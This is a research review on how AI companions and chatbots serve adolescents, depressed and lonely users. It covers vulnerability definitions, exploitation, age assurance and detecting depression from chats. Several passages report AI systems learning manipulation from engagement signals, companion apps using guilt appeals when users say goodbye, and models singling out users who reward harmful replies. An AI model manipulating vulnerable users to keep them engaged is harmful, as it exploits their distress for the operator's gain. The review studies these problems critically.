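# Adolescents, depressed people and lonely people as users of emotionally responsive AI: how they are identified, whether optimisation exploits them, and how they are protected

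## Who counts as vulnerable, and what exploitation by optimisation would mean

Emotionally responsive AI systems are conversational programs that adapt their replies to the feelings a user expresses or appears to have. Some are AI companions, chatbots that companies design for an ongoing personal relationship, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, lists personalisation and memory among the features that sustain such a relationship. General assistants such as ChatGPT count too, because people bring them the same troubles they bring to companions. Critics say the makers of these systems exploit adolescents, people with depression and lonely people by tuning the systems to please users or keep them talking. This criticism combines several claims, and evidence for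 one often does not support the others.

A developer can optimise an AI system for anything it can measure, such as thumbs-up ratings on single replies, session length, retention (whether the user comes back the next day or month) and paid subscriptions. None of these measures how the user is doing. In training, engineers can adjust the model so that the kinds of reply that scored well become more probable. In product testing, they can give two versions of the system to different users and keep the one with the better figures, which works even if the model itself never learns from users.

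Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain that a system can learn to manipulate users without anyone planning it. If manipulation raises approval, clicks or watch time, training on those signals rewards it. Their example is a video recommender that draws viewers into a long series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. The time span of the objective also matters. A single recommendation won't make someone addicted, but a system that optimises over many steps can move a user towards addiction gradually. Optimising for next month's retention therefore leaves more scope for this than optimising for the rating of one message.

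### How studies define the three groups

Age is the easiest measure to state. Surveys about adolescents and chatbots often cover ages 13 to 17, as does the large survey of teenagers' use of companions that *I am here for you* (2025) cites. This range is used partly for convenience, and an average over it can hide differences between ages. Younger adolescents are more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to a chatbot, according to the same paper.

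Researchers usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often each of nine symptoms has troubled the respondent over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and researchers usually count people who score 10 or more as depressed. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) tested that cutoff against interviews with 580 patients, conducted by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 (88%) scored 10 or more, and 88% of the other patients scored below 10.

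Of the 103 patients in the original study who scored 10 or above, 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Later results are similar. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 44,503 people in which the cut-off of 10 correctly identified 85% of those with major depression and 85% of those without it. A chatbot study that labels users depressed on this basis has therefore found people with a raised chance of depression, many of whom a clinician would not diagnose. The patients in the original study were also all adults, so the cut-off may not be accurate for a fifteen-year-old.

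Loneliness is harder to measure because it is a feeling about one's relationships, which counting them does not capture. The World Health Organization, in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes it as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the connections people want and those they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of connections. Isolated people may or may not feel lonely, as *Toward a transdiagnostic modifier for clinically significant loneliness in psychiatry* points out, and someone with a spouse and a full calendar can feel very lonely. When Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) wrote *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, most studies of older people's relationships still counted contacts and did not measure loneliness. Hours with a companion chatbot could lower a person's loneliness score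 while leaving that person more isolated, and a study that measures only one of the two would miss this.

The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, now in its third version. It has twenty items, each scored from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals range from 20 to 80. It has no official cut-off, and researchers use very different ones. *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* sets it at 60, while *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* counts anything above 43 as high loneliness. Hughes and colleagues wrote a three-item scale for telephone surveys, with totals from 3 to 9. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* classes people who score 6 or more on it as lonely.

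The groups also overlap. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined depression, anxiety and loneliness scores for users of three chatbots into a single measure of psychological risk because the scores were so closely correlated. A finding about depressed users may therefore actually be about lonely users, or vice versa.

Loneliness can last an evening or most of a life, and *A Moment Versus a Lifetime* finds little agreement on where temporary loneliness ends and chronic loneliness begins; an early criterion was two years. Some studies measure both momentary loneliness and the general tendency to feel lonely. *The Association Between Loneliness and Inflammation* used the three-item scale for the general tendency, then asked people one question about momentary loneliness five times a day for two weeks. The two measures agree only partly. In *Sustained High‐Loneliness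 States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, average momentary loneliness correlated with the lasting trait at 0.47 among healthy people and at 0.21 among people with persistent depression, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two correlations was not significant either, so they don't establish that depression weakens the link. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, so a questionnaire filled in at sign-up is a poor guide to how lonely a user will be on a particular night.

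An acute crisis is the extreme case of temporary vulnerability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of one. The share is presumably larger over a year, and a list of vulnerable groups would not include everyone affected. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found people turning to AI in crisis even when they had strong support. Among the conversations that showed vulnerability, robust support systems appeared more often than collapsed ones.

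Research ethics and child protection have traditionally treated vulnerability as a label that triggers special rules for everyone in certain groups. The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that a label hides who within the group is actually at risk, and proposes layers instead, which a person can acquire and lose one at a time. In her example, retold in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits reproductive rights, not because she is a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source, which can be the human condition itself, a person's situation, or an attempt to help that makes matters worse, which they call "pathogenic". A companion that a lonely person takes up for comfort, and that then crowds out friends, would fit the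 last description. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply both ideas to chatbots and conclude that group membership should raise the starting level of protection but not settle how the system treats someone. They make a large concession to labels in the case of minors. Their main worry there is that thousands of ordinary chats teach a young person what a relationship is, and since no single chat gives any sign of this, age is the only warning available.

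### Four claims inside one charge

The charge that optimisation exploits lonely users usually includes a claim that they are over-represented, meaning that lonely people make up a larger share of users, or of heavy users, than of the population. A survey with a sound comparison group can establish this. For instance, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations. This figure is consistent with either a harmful product or a helpful one, since lonely people may seek out a product that helps them, just as sick people go to hospitals.

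Greater susceptibility means that the same behaviour by the system has a larger effect on members of a vulnerable group than on other people, which statisticians call effect modification. To measure it, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns lonely people and others to a system with or without the behaviour, then compares the size of the effect in each group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises an audit in which five of six companion apps met a user's goodbye with guilt appeals or similar tactics. The tactics raised engagement in a general-population sample, but this does not show whether they work better on lonely people. *Beyond Her* (2026) sorted users of role-play companions into four groups by psychological profile and found that the groups' emotions and depressive symptoms followed different paths during and after use. That is suggestive,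 but people with and without such problems might well follow different paths over the same period even without using a companion.

Differential treatment means that the system behaves one way towards members of the group and another way towards outsiders who say similar things. This is hard to show, mainly because the two groups have to be saying similar things. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested several chatbots with simulated users who had various mental health problems and conversational aims, and found that the pattern of risk depended on the problem, the aim and the combination of the two. But a simulated user with obsessive-compulsive disorder also types different things, and a responsive system ought to answer them differently.

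Chu and colleagues come closer to the right test. They sorted the user messages in about 47,000 conversation turns into five kinds, such as distress about an outside event or a request for help, and compared the replies that high-risk and low-risk users received to the same kind of message. Replies from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, contained fewer follow-up questions when the user was high-risk. The five kinds are broad, though, and Chu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

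Even if a system treats lonely users worse, it may not have learned to do so from their ratings or return visits. It may have picked up manipulative habits from the human writing in its original training data, or a designer may have put them into its instructions. Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive exists whenever a behaviour would raise the system's score, but the system may never act on it, because it had too little data or training or because it learned some other behaviour instead. To show that optimisation is the cause, researchers have to compare the same model before and after tuning, or compare versions of it tuned for two different targets. Experimenters have done this with simulated users, and some models did learn to single out the users who rewarded harmful replies.

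Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a chatbot that flatters everybody equally may still do more damage to a depressed person than to a cheerful one.

### The same figures, read three ways

Over-representation and susceptibility are the easiest two to confuse, and a hypothetical example shows the difference. An AI companion has 10,000 users, 2,000 of whom are lonely. The company can give its users a neutral design or a more engaging one, and some become heavy users under each.

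| | Neutral design | Engaging design | Rise in percentage points | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users (2,000) | 6% (120 people) | 10% (200 people) | 4 | two thirds |
| Other users (8,000) | 3% (240 people) | 5% (400 people) | 2 | two thirds |
| Lonely share of heavy users | one third (120 of 360) | one third (200 of 600) | none | none |

Lonely people are a fifth of all users but a third of heavy users under both designs. A survey of heavy users would therefore find the same share whether or not the company had built the engaging version, so we cannot tell from the share alone whether that version exploits lonely people. The share could even fall while their heavy use rose by more percentage points than everyone else's. If the engaging design had raised the lonely group's rate of heavy use to 9% instead of 10%, their share of heavy users would have fallen to 31%, although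 their rate would still have risen by three percentage points, compared with two for everyone else.

Whether lonely users are more susceptible in this example depends on the measure. Their rate of heavy use rose by twice as many percentage points as other users' rate, but both rates grew by two thirds. On the odds scale, which many statistical models use, the odds of heavy use rose by a factor of 1.74 for lonely users and 1.70 for the rest, a difference that a real study would struggle to detect. All three comparisons are correct. Percentage points are the better guide to harm because they reflect how many people are affected. Moving 1,000 lonely users to the engaging design produces 40 more heavy users, compared with 20 for every 1,000 other users. The proportional figure is more relevant to mechanism, since equal ratios suggest that the design multiplied a difference that was already there.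 Readers can work out all three comparisons if a study reports all four rates, but not if it reports only a single ratio.

### When "exploits" is the right word

Heavy use may be good for people, bad for them or neither, so the example does not yet amount to exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) opens by defining exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player who attacks a weakness in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong, because exploitation requires some unfairness to one side as well as a gain for the other.

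Harm is exploitation only if the company gains from the user's vulnerability. If a chatbot deepens a depressed user's brooding and the user cancels the subscription, the product is dangerous, but the company has not exploited the user, because it did not profit from the depression.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a transaction unfair, but most don't think it has to leave the exploited person worse off. In a standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker survives, and so is better off than with no sale, but worse off than with a fair one. Similarly, even if a trial shows that lonely people feel better with a companion chatbot than with nothing, the company may still be exploiting them if it takes hours and fees that a fair version of the product would not. Alan Wertheimer's test for a fair price is what a competitive market would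 charge if neither side could take special advantage of the other's weak judgement or desperate situation. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent might be the hours and payments a user would accept when calm and aware of how the product works, which usage logs don't record.

It also matters whether a company must single people out to exploit them. John Locke held that a merchant may charge a starving town the high going rate for corn, but may not charge a captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. On that view, the claim to establish would be that the company treats vulnerable users differently from others. Robert Goodin's account is broader. He defines exploitation as pressing an advantage against vulnerable people when one ought to protect them, whatever made them vulnerable, and a single design for all users could do that. Hillel Steiner's account is narrower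 because it requires that an earlier injustice made the bad bargain possible, which would exclude a person who is lonely through bad luck. That condition looks too strict for depression and loneliness, which often have no culprit, because a seller of fake cures is not excused by the fact that the illness was nobody's fault.

Optimisation could exploit users even if nobody intends it to. Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that people can exploit others without meaning to. Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that the gains wrong the other side, because unfair deals are common and often neither party knows who came off worse. Neither account requires the AI itself to intend exploitation. Carroll and colleagues use a system's "intent" only in a technical sense, roughly that it plans how its behaviour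 will affect some objective, and they hold its designers responsible. Ferguson's condition therefore applies to the company. A firm that optimises for retention without knowing whom it affects might escape the charge at first, but it loses that defence once its own data or published research shows that some of the extra use comes from people it harms.

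## Identifying minors: how age is declared, verified and predicted

Whether a company ought to have known that it was serving a child depends partly on how hard it tried to find out. Age assurance means establishing a user's age, by methods that range from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. Adolescents are in one respect easier to identify than depressed or lonely people, because documents can prove a person's age. But a chatbot receives little more than text from a stranger, and protections for minors have no effect on an account that the company believes is an adult's. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) describes working out which accounts belong to children as the linchpin of the safety measures that Meta, Google and other companies are adding.

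### Asking the user, the parent or the phone

Most services first ask users to enter a birth date or tick a box marked "18 or over". This costs almost nothing, but it fails when a child lies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it. Adults have little reason to claim to be children, so nearly all the errors record children as adults.

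A declared age can still matter legally, because a company can't easily deny knowing what a user told it. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on the Georgetown law school's website, examines a Colorado law that puts extra duties on platforms that know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is under 18. The report lists ways Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI could tell that a user is a minor, starting with the age given at sign-up. Another is age-related data in network traffic, the information an app sends over the internet while someone uses it.

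Parents can supply the birth date instead. A parent enters it once when setting up a child's phone or account, and the operating system or app store can then pass an age band, such as "13 to 15", to each app that requests it. The app never handles a document. But the account may not reflect the user's age. A child looks like an adult if they use a hand-me-down phone still logged in to a parent's account, or if they opened their own account and lied about their age. An adult whose parents never updated the family settings could still be classed as a minor. McConvey (2026), in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, reports that the state's new laws are meant to make device-based checks the standard.

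### Documents and faces

A document check demands more of the user, who photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card so that software can read the birth date. The software may also compare the document's photo with a selfie taken on the spot, which makes it harder for a teenager to use an older sister's licence. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes such a check by Persona, an outside verification company. If the document is genuine and belongs to the person holding it, there is hardly any room for error about age. Mistakes arise when a teenager resembles the older relative on the card or persuades an adult to do the check for them. An adult who has no valid document, or none that Persona accepts, cannot pass.

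Facial age estimation requires only a selfie. Developers train software on photographs of people whose ages are known, and it then estimates the age of a new face without identifying the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software. According to NIST, the most accurate algorithm in 2014 came within five years of the true age for 67% of photographs, with an average error of 4.3 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested newer algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The lowest average error on the visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years.

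An error of about three years is too large to separate people of 17 from people of 18. Services that use the technology can therefore set the passing age well above the legal age, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Under this policy, which NIST calls Challenge-25, a person passes if the software estimates their age at 25 or more, and everyone else has to prove their age some other way. The table shows the share of people of each true age who passed in the August 2025 update of the NIST results, based on the photographs from immigration offices. Idemia's algorithm passed the fewest 17-year-olds and Ailu's the most. Anthropic uses the company Yoti for age checks on its chatbot Claude.

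| True age | Idemia, threshold 25 | Yoti, threshold 25 | Yoti, threshold 28 | Ailu, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 7.3% | 71.7% |

A low pass rate is good for the 14- and 17-year-olds, who should be stopped, but bad for the 18- and 20-year-olds, who should get through. Idemia's algorithm stopped 98% of the 17-year-olds, but it also stopped 97% of the 18-year-olds and 90% of the 20-year-olds. A user just over 18 will therefore usually fail a selfie check with a safe margin and need a document check as well. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) reports that regulators accept false positive rates of 3% to 10%. At a threshold of 25, the better algorithms meet that standard for 17-year-olds, but the worst far exceed the limit. Dermalog's two earlier algorithms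 passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds, but by May 2026 the company had the lowest Challenge-25 rate in the test, at 1.7% (±1 percentage point), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

These averages conceal large differences between groups. At a threshold of 25, the Yoti algorithm in the table passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys. One Innovatrics algorithm passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, against 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. Accuracy also depends on photograph quality. Among people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 years on immigration-office photographs to 4.3 years on border officials' webcam pictures, which are probably closer to a bedroom selfie. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, cosmetics or other tricks, so a teenager who tries to look older may pass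 more often than the table suggests. The results also do not cover every supplier, and Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, is not listed under its own name among the developers in the 2025 update.

### Predicting age from behaviour

Age prediction requires nothing from the user. A model uses data the company already holds to estimate how likely it is that an account belongs to a minor, and the company acts if the estimate crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account, its usual times of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age as signals. The company's help page adds the general topics users discuss. No single signal is conclusive. A teacher who prepares lessons with ChatGPT discusses school topics during school hours and could easily look like a pupil, while a teenager who asks about programming at midnight could look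 like an adult.

ChatGPT puts users into a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its model estimates that they are under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The prediction can override the birth date given at sign-up, and it can change as the model receives more data. When an updated prediction suggests that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version and sends an email and a prompt to verify. An adult can then take a live selfie or upload a document through Persona, depending on the country; in Italy, Persona may ask for both. Until then, the account keeps working with the teen restrictions. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. This prevents an adult from being misclassified again, but it also means that the model won't reassess a 17-year-old who wrongly passes the selfie check.

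OpenAI has not published error rates for its age-prediction system. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. To measure how many minors the system misses, a company needs accounts whose true ages it knows, and minors who lied at sign-up and never verified their age are the least likely to be in that sample. If those minors also behave more like adults, the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

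A test by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy organisation, went considerably worse. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and it replied with remarks about what people are like at that age. The testers were only posing as teenagers, so their hours and habits may have looked like those of adults, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. These limitations might explain why the system missed the hints about homework, but they do not justify its failure to act on an age that the user has stated outright. That failure suggests that information from conversations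 does not reliably reach the system that classifies accounts.

The predictor also misclassifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were stuck in the teen version after the worldwide launch. Such complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because adults whom the system classified correctly had no reason to complain.

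Character.AI built its own model to infer users' ages in late 2025, as it prepared to close open-ended chats to minors. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the model used the types of characters a user chose and other data from the site and third parties. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reports that users whom existing account signals did not clear could then take a selfie through Persona, which asked for a document only if the selfie failed. Some adults were flagged as minors and had no way to verify their age, and the company told them to file a support ticket. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*), so its system is now mainly of interest as a design.

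Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. New users must confirm that they are 18 or over, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* states that the company disables accounts on "indicators of minor activity", but does not list the indicators. The account's owner receives an email with a link to Yoti and can regain access by verifying their age with a selfie, a document or Yoti's app. An adult mistaken for a minor is therefore worse off on Claude than on ChatGPT, because they lose the whole service until the check succeeds.

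In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of American account holders from data such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Adults who are wrongly flagged can appeal with a selfie or a document. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* likens OpenAI's method to Google's. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would close its AI characters to users who had given a teenager's birth date, and to users who said they were adults but whom it suspected, based on its age prediction, of being teenagers. Meta later settled a child safety case, and the settlement's requirements are most detailed on age assurance, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

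Discord, a chat platform, uses a model that assigns an age group only when confidence is high. Everyone else goes through a standard age check, according to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. This should reduce the number of adults mistaken for minors and minors mistaken for adults, but it sends more people to a selfie or document check.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

Suppose that a chatbot has one million users, of whom 5% are minors, and that its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It flags 45,000 of the 50,000 minors and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 47,500 of the 950,000 adults, so only 49% of the flagged users are minors. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is low here because there are nineteen adults for every minor. If 20% of users were minors, the same predictor would flag 180,000 minors and 40,000 adults,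 and 82% of the flagged users would be minors. A predictor can therefore be more precise on an app with many teenage users than on a general assistant.

The company can also move the threshold. The middle row of the next table repeats the example with 5% minors, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same predictor.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults cleared | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors among those flagged |
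|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags few) | 70% | 99% | 15,000 | 9,500 | 79% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Low (flags many) | 97% | 85% | 1,500 | 142,500 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 10,000 more minors and flags 38,000 more adults, or about four adults for each extra minor. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 3,500 more minors and flags 95,000 more adults, or 27 for each. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to the adults who are flagged. Restricting some romantic roleplay for 27 adults until they take a selfie may be justified to protect one child, but locking them out of their accounts is harder to justify.

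Most of the 47,500 flagged adults could regain the adult version on appeal, at least if they have an identity document. But flagged minors can appeal too. If all 45,000 tried a selfie check that wrongly passed 5% of them, 2,250 would regain the adult version, raising the number of minors using it from 5,000 to 7,250.

### The privacy objection

A service that verifies age has to collect evidence from adults as well as children. In the example, checking every user's documents would mean taking identity papers from 950,000 adults to find 50,000 minors. This is a particular concern for emotionally responsive systems, because people tell them about suicidal thoughts, affairs and illnesses that they would not want anyone to connect with a passport. Some people may stop asking for help if they have to identify themselves first. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety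 for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) regards age verification as an ineffective idea that legislators have carried over from social media. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Companies reply that they do not need to hold the evidence themselves. Persona deletes a user's document or selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. Yoti deletes its data as soon as the check ends and gives Anthropic only a pass or a fail. Discord's facial age estimation runs entirely on the user's device, so neither Discord nor its suppliers receive the selfie.

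Estimation on the device is the strongest of these replies, because nobody can leak a picture that never left the phone. Outside checkers and deletion rules require more trust from users. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had been using to review age appeals. A promise about one kind of check also may not cover the others a company runs. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an Anthropic privacy policy under which the company may also verify age or identity through Persona, in which case the data collected can include an image of the identity document and its number.

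Age prediction partly addresses the objection, since only the 92,500 flagged users in the example would have any reason to show a face or a document. But the company has to profile all one million users to find them. Discord keeps message content out of its model. A chatbot company that did the same would lose much of its evidence, because most of what its users produce is conversation. OpenAI lets eligible users avoid prediction by verifying their age, but they still have to provide some data to do so.

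### What age leaves out

Even perfect age checks would give the same label to a 17-year-old with close friends who uses a chatbot for chemistry homework and a 17-year-old who has stopped going to school and talks to it all night. A 19-year-old in the second situation would get no label. ChatGPT moves users out of the teen version once their verified birth date shows that they have turned 18, even if nothing else about them has changed. Xu and colleagues argue for treating age as a warning, which supports a higher starting level of protection for minors but doesn't help identify which minors are in trouble.

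A single category for everyone under 18 also hides the differences between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Narrower age bands would help, but they are hard to estimate from faces. In October 2024, the best algorithm in NIST's test for children placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that band, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

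## Identifying depression, loneliness and acute distress from conversation

A company can check a user's age by asking for a passport, but no document shows that someone is depressed or lonely. It could send users a questionnaire, but those it most needs to identify are often the first to stop answering. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a mental health app in which the more depressed participants tended to drop out early. The company therefore has to infer depression and loneliness from what users write and how they use the chatbot.

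### What a chatbot can observe

The clearest evidence is a direct statement, such as "I haven't got out of bed since Tuesday", but it can mislead because the user may be quoting a friend, writing a short story or describing a bad period in the past. Most struggling users say nothing this clear in most of their chats, so researchers also look for weaker signs in word choice, hours of use, changes over time and, where there is audio, the voice.

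Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, measured several of these signs in the donated histories of 766 users in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants also completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts), and 195 of them scored 10 or more. This group used words such as "I" and "my" about 31 times per 1,000 words, against 25 for everyone else, and used slightly more absolutist words. They held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7%. Loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2% of their conversations, against 0.8%. Among people with at least six active months, the higher scorers also had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations, a pattern that a system reading one chat at a time would miss.

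These are differences between averages, and the two groups overlap heavily. Someone who types at 3 a.m. may have insomnia, a night shift or a new baby. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from language alone who scored 10 or more, their best model reached an AUROC of 0.591. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model identified 49% of the higher scorers, and 34% of the people it flagged belonged to that group, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random.

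### Depression: from Reddit posts to chatbot logs

Researchers worked on this problem for years before chatbots became popular, mostly using public posts on Reddit. The eRisk benchmark, a yearly competition, began in 2017. In its early-detection task, a server releases each user's writings in chronological order, and after every instalment a competing system either raises an alarm, which it cannot withdraw, or keeps reading (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). The score rewards both accuracy and speed. A chatbot company faces the same choice, since waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays help.

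The 2025 test covered 102 depressed users and 807 others. For the first time, it included the whole discussion around each post, because a bland reply can reveal hopelessness when it answers someone's plea. In a pilot task, teams questioned language models that played people with possible depression, and *eRisk 2026* made such conversations a main task. Human readers also find it hard to identify signs of depression. In another 2025 task, three judges decided which sentences revealed something about the writer's sadness. At least two judges accepted 296 of the 581 candidates, but all three accepted only 167.

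CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs competitions that focus more on how a person changes. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025) describes the 2025 training data as 30 Reddit timelines containing 343 posts, with well-being scores. For the 2026 competition, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had three language models vote on the dominant state of mind in each post, then trained classifiers on those labels to find when a user's mood shifted. Their entry came first in one part of the labelling task and fourth in detecting change. For a chatbot, detecting acute distress is closer to finding these shifts than to deciding once whether a user is depressed.

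The labels in this research vary in quality. Much of the research relies on what users disclose about their own mental health, as *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) notes, whereas professionals annotated the 2026 CLPsych data. Self-disclosure identifies only people who know they are ill and say so publicly. People who don't disclose their depression end up in the comparison group, so a detector trained on such data learns to classify people like them as not depressed.

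Recent studies mostly use PHQ scores as the ground truth. Tieleman and colleagues studied 3,953 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. They adapted an open language model to output a score from a user's first week of messages, and tested it on 422 users it had not seen. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) used a language model with no special training for the task to analyse 1,108 recorded primary care visits.

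| Study | Text | Share labelled depressed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | General ChatGPT histories | 25% | 0.59 |
| Chen and colleagues | Primary care visits | 23% | 0.77 |
| Tieleman and colleagues | First week with a mental health chatbot | about 80% | 0.88 |

Accuracy is highest where people came to talk about their mood, and lowest in histories full of emails and homework. The difference can't all be attributed to the kind of text, because the studies also used different models. Sehgal and colleagues' best predictor was a simple model that counted words by category, and a large model trained on the same histories might do better.

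The Ash model's flags would be less reliable on a chatbot where fewer users score 10 or more. At that cut-off, the model correctly flagged 92% of the users who scored 10 or more (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 64% of those who scored lower (its specificity). Of the users it flagged, 91% did score 10 or more, but so did 80% of all the users tested. If the same sensitivity and specificity held on a general chatbot where 10% of users score 10 or more, the model would correctly flag 92 out of 1,000 users and wrongly flag 324, so only 22% of its flags would be right. It was also poor at recognising people who are well, placing just one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right band. All the researchers work for Ash's developer, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

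Detectors can also be less accurate on populations that differ from the one they were trained on. Tieleman and colleagues cite a model trained on the Facebook posts of White participants, whose predictions correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among White users and 0.13 among Black users. They also cite evidence that many models trained on a popular set of clinical interviews owed their accuracy to the interviewer's scripted questions rather than the patient's answers. The Ash model could have a similar problem because it processes the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages. If its predictions rely on patterns specific to Ash's replies, it may fail on a chatbot that writes differently.

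Some of the apparent errors come from inaccurate questionnaire scores, so even a perfect detector would not match every score. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model audit 750 conversations, and in 10% it found statements that contradicted the user's PHQ-9 score. In *DepressLLM* (2025), psychiatrists reviewed cases in which a model and the PHQ-9 disagreed. They often judged the model's answer appropriate, and suggested that some scores reflected physical complaints or respondents' poor awareness of their own mood.

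### Loneliness

Less of this work has studied loneliness, and the results are weaker. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded telephone interviews with 310 older adults. Lonelier people referred less to other people and expressed more uncertainty and negative feeling. Flat, monotonous speech was associated with less loneliness, not more. Predictions from words alone correlated with loneliness scores at 0.283, predictions from the voice alone at 0.195, and predictions from both at 0.298, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in loneliness.

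The markers differed by race in this study too. For Black participants, the standard word categories showed no significant link with high loneliness, and the combined model's correlation was 0.219, compared with 0.343 for White participants. Khandode and colleagues think the word lists miss culturally specific ways of expressing loneliness. The participants were also older adults answering an interviewer, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers typing to a companion.

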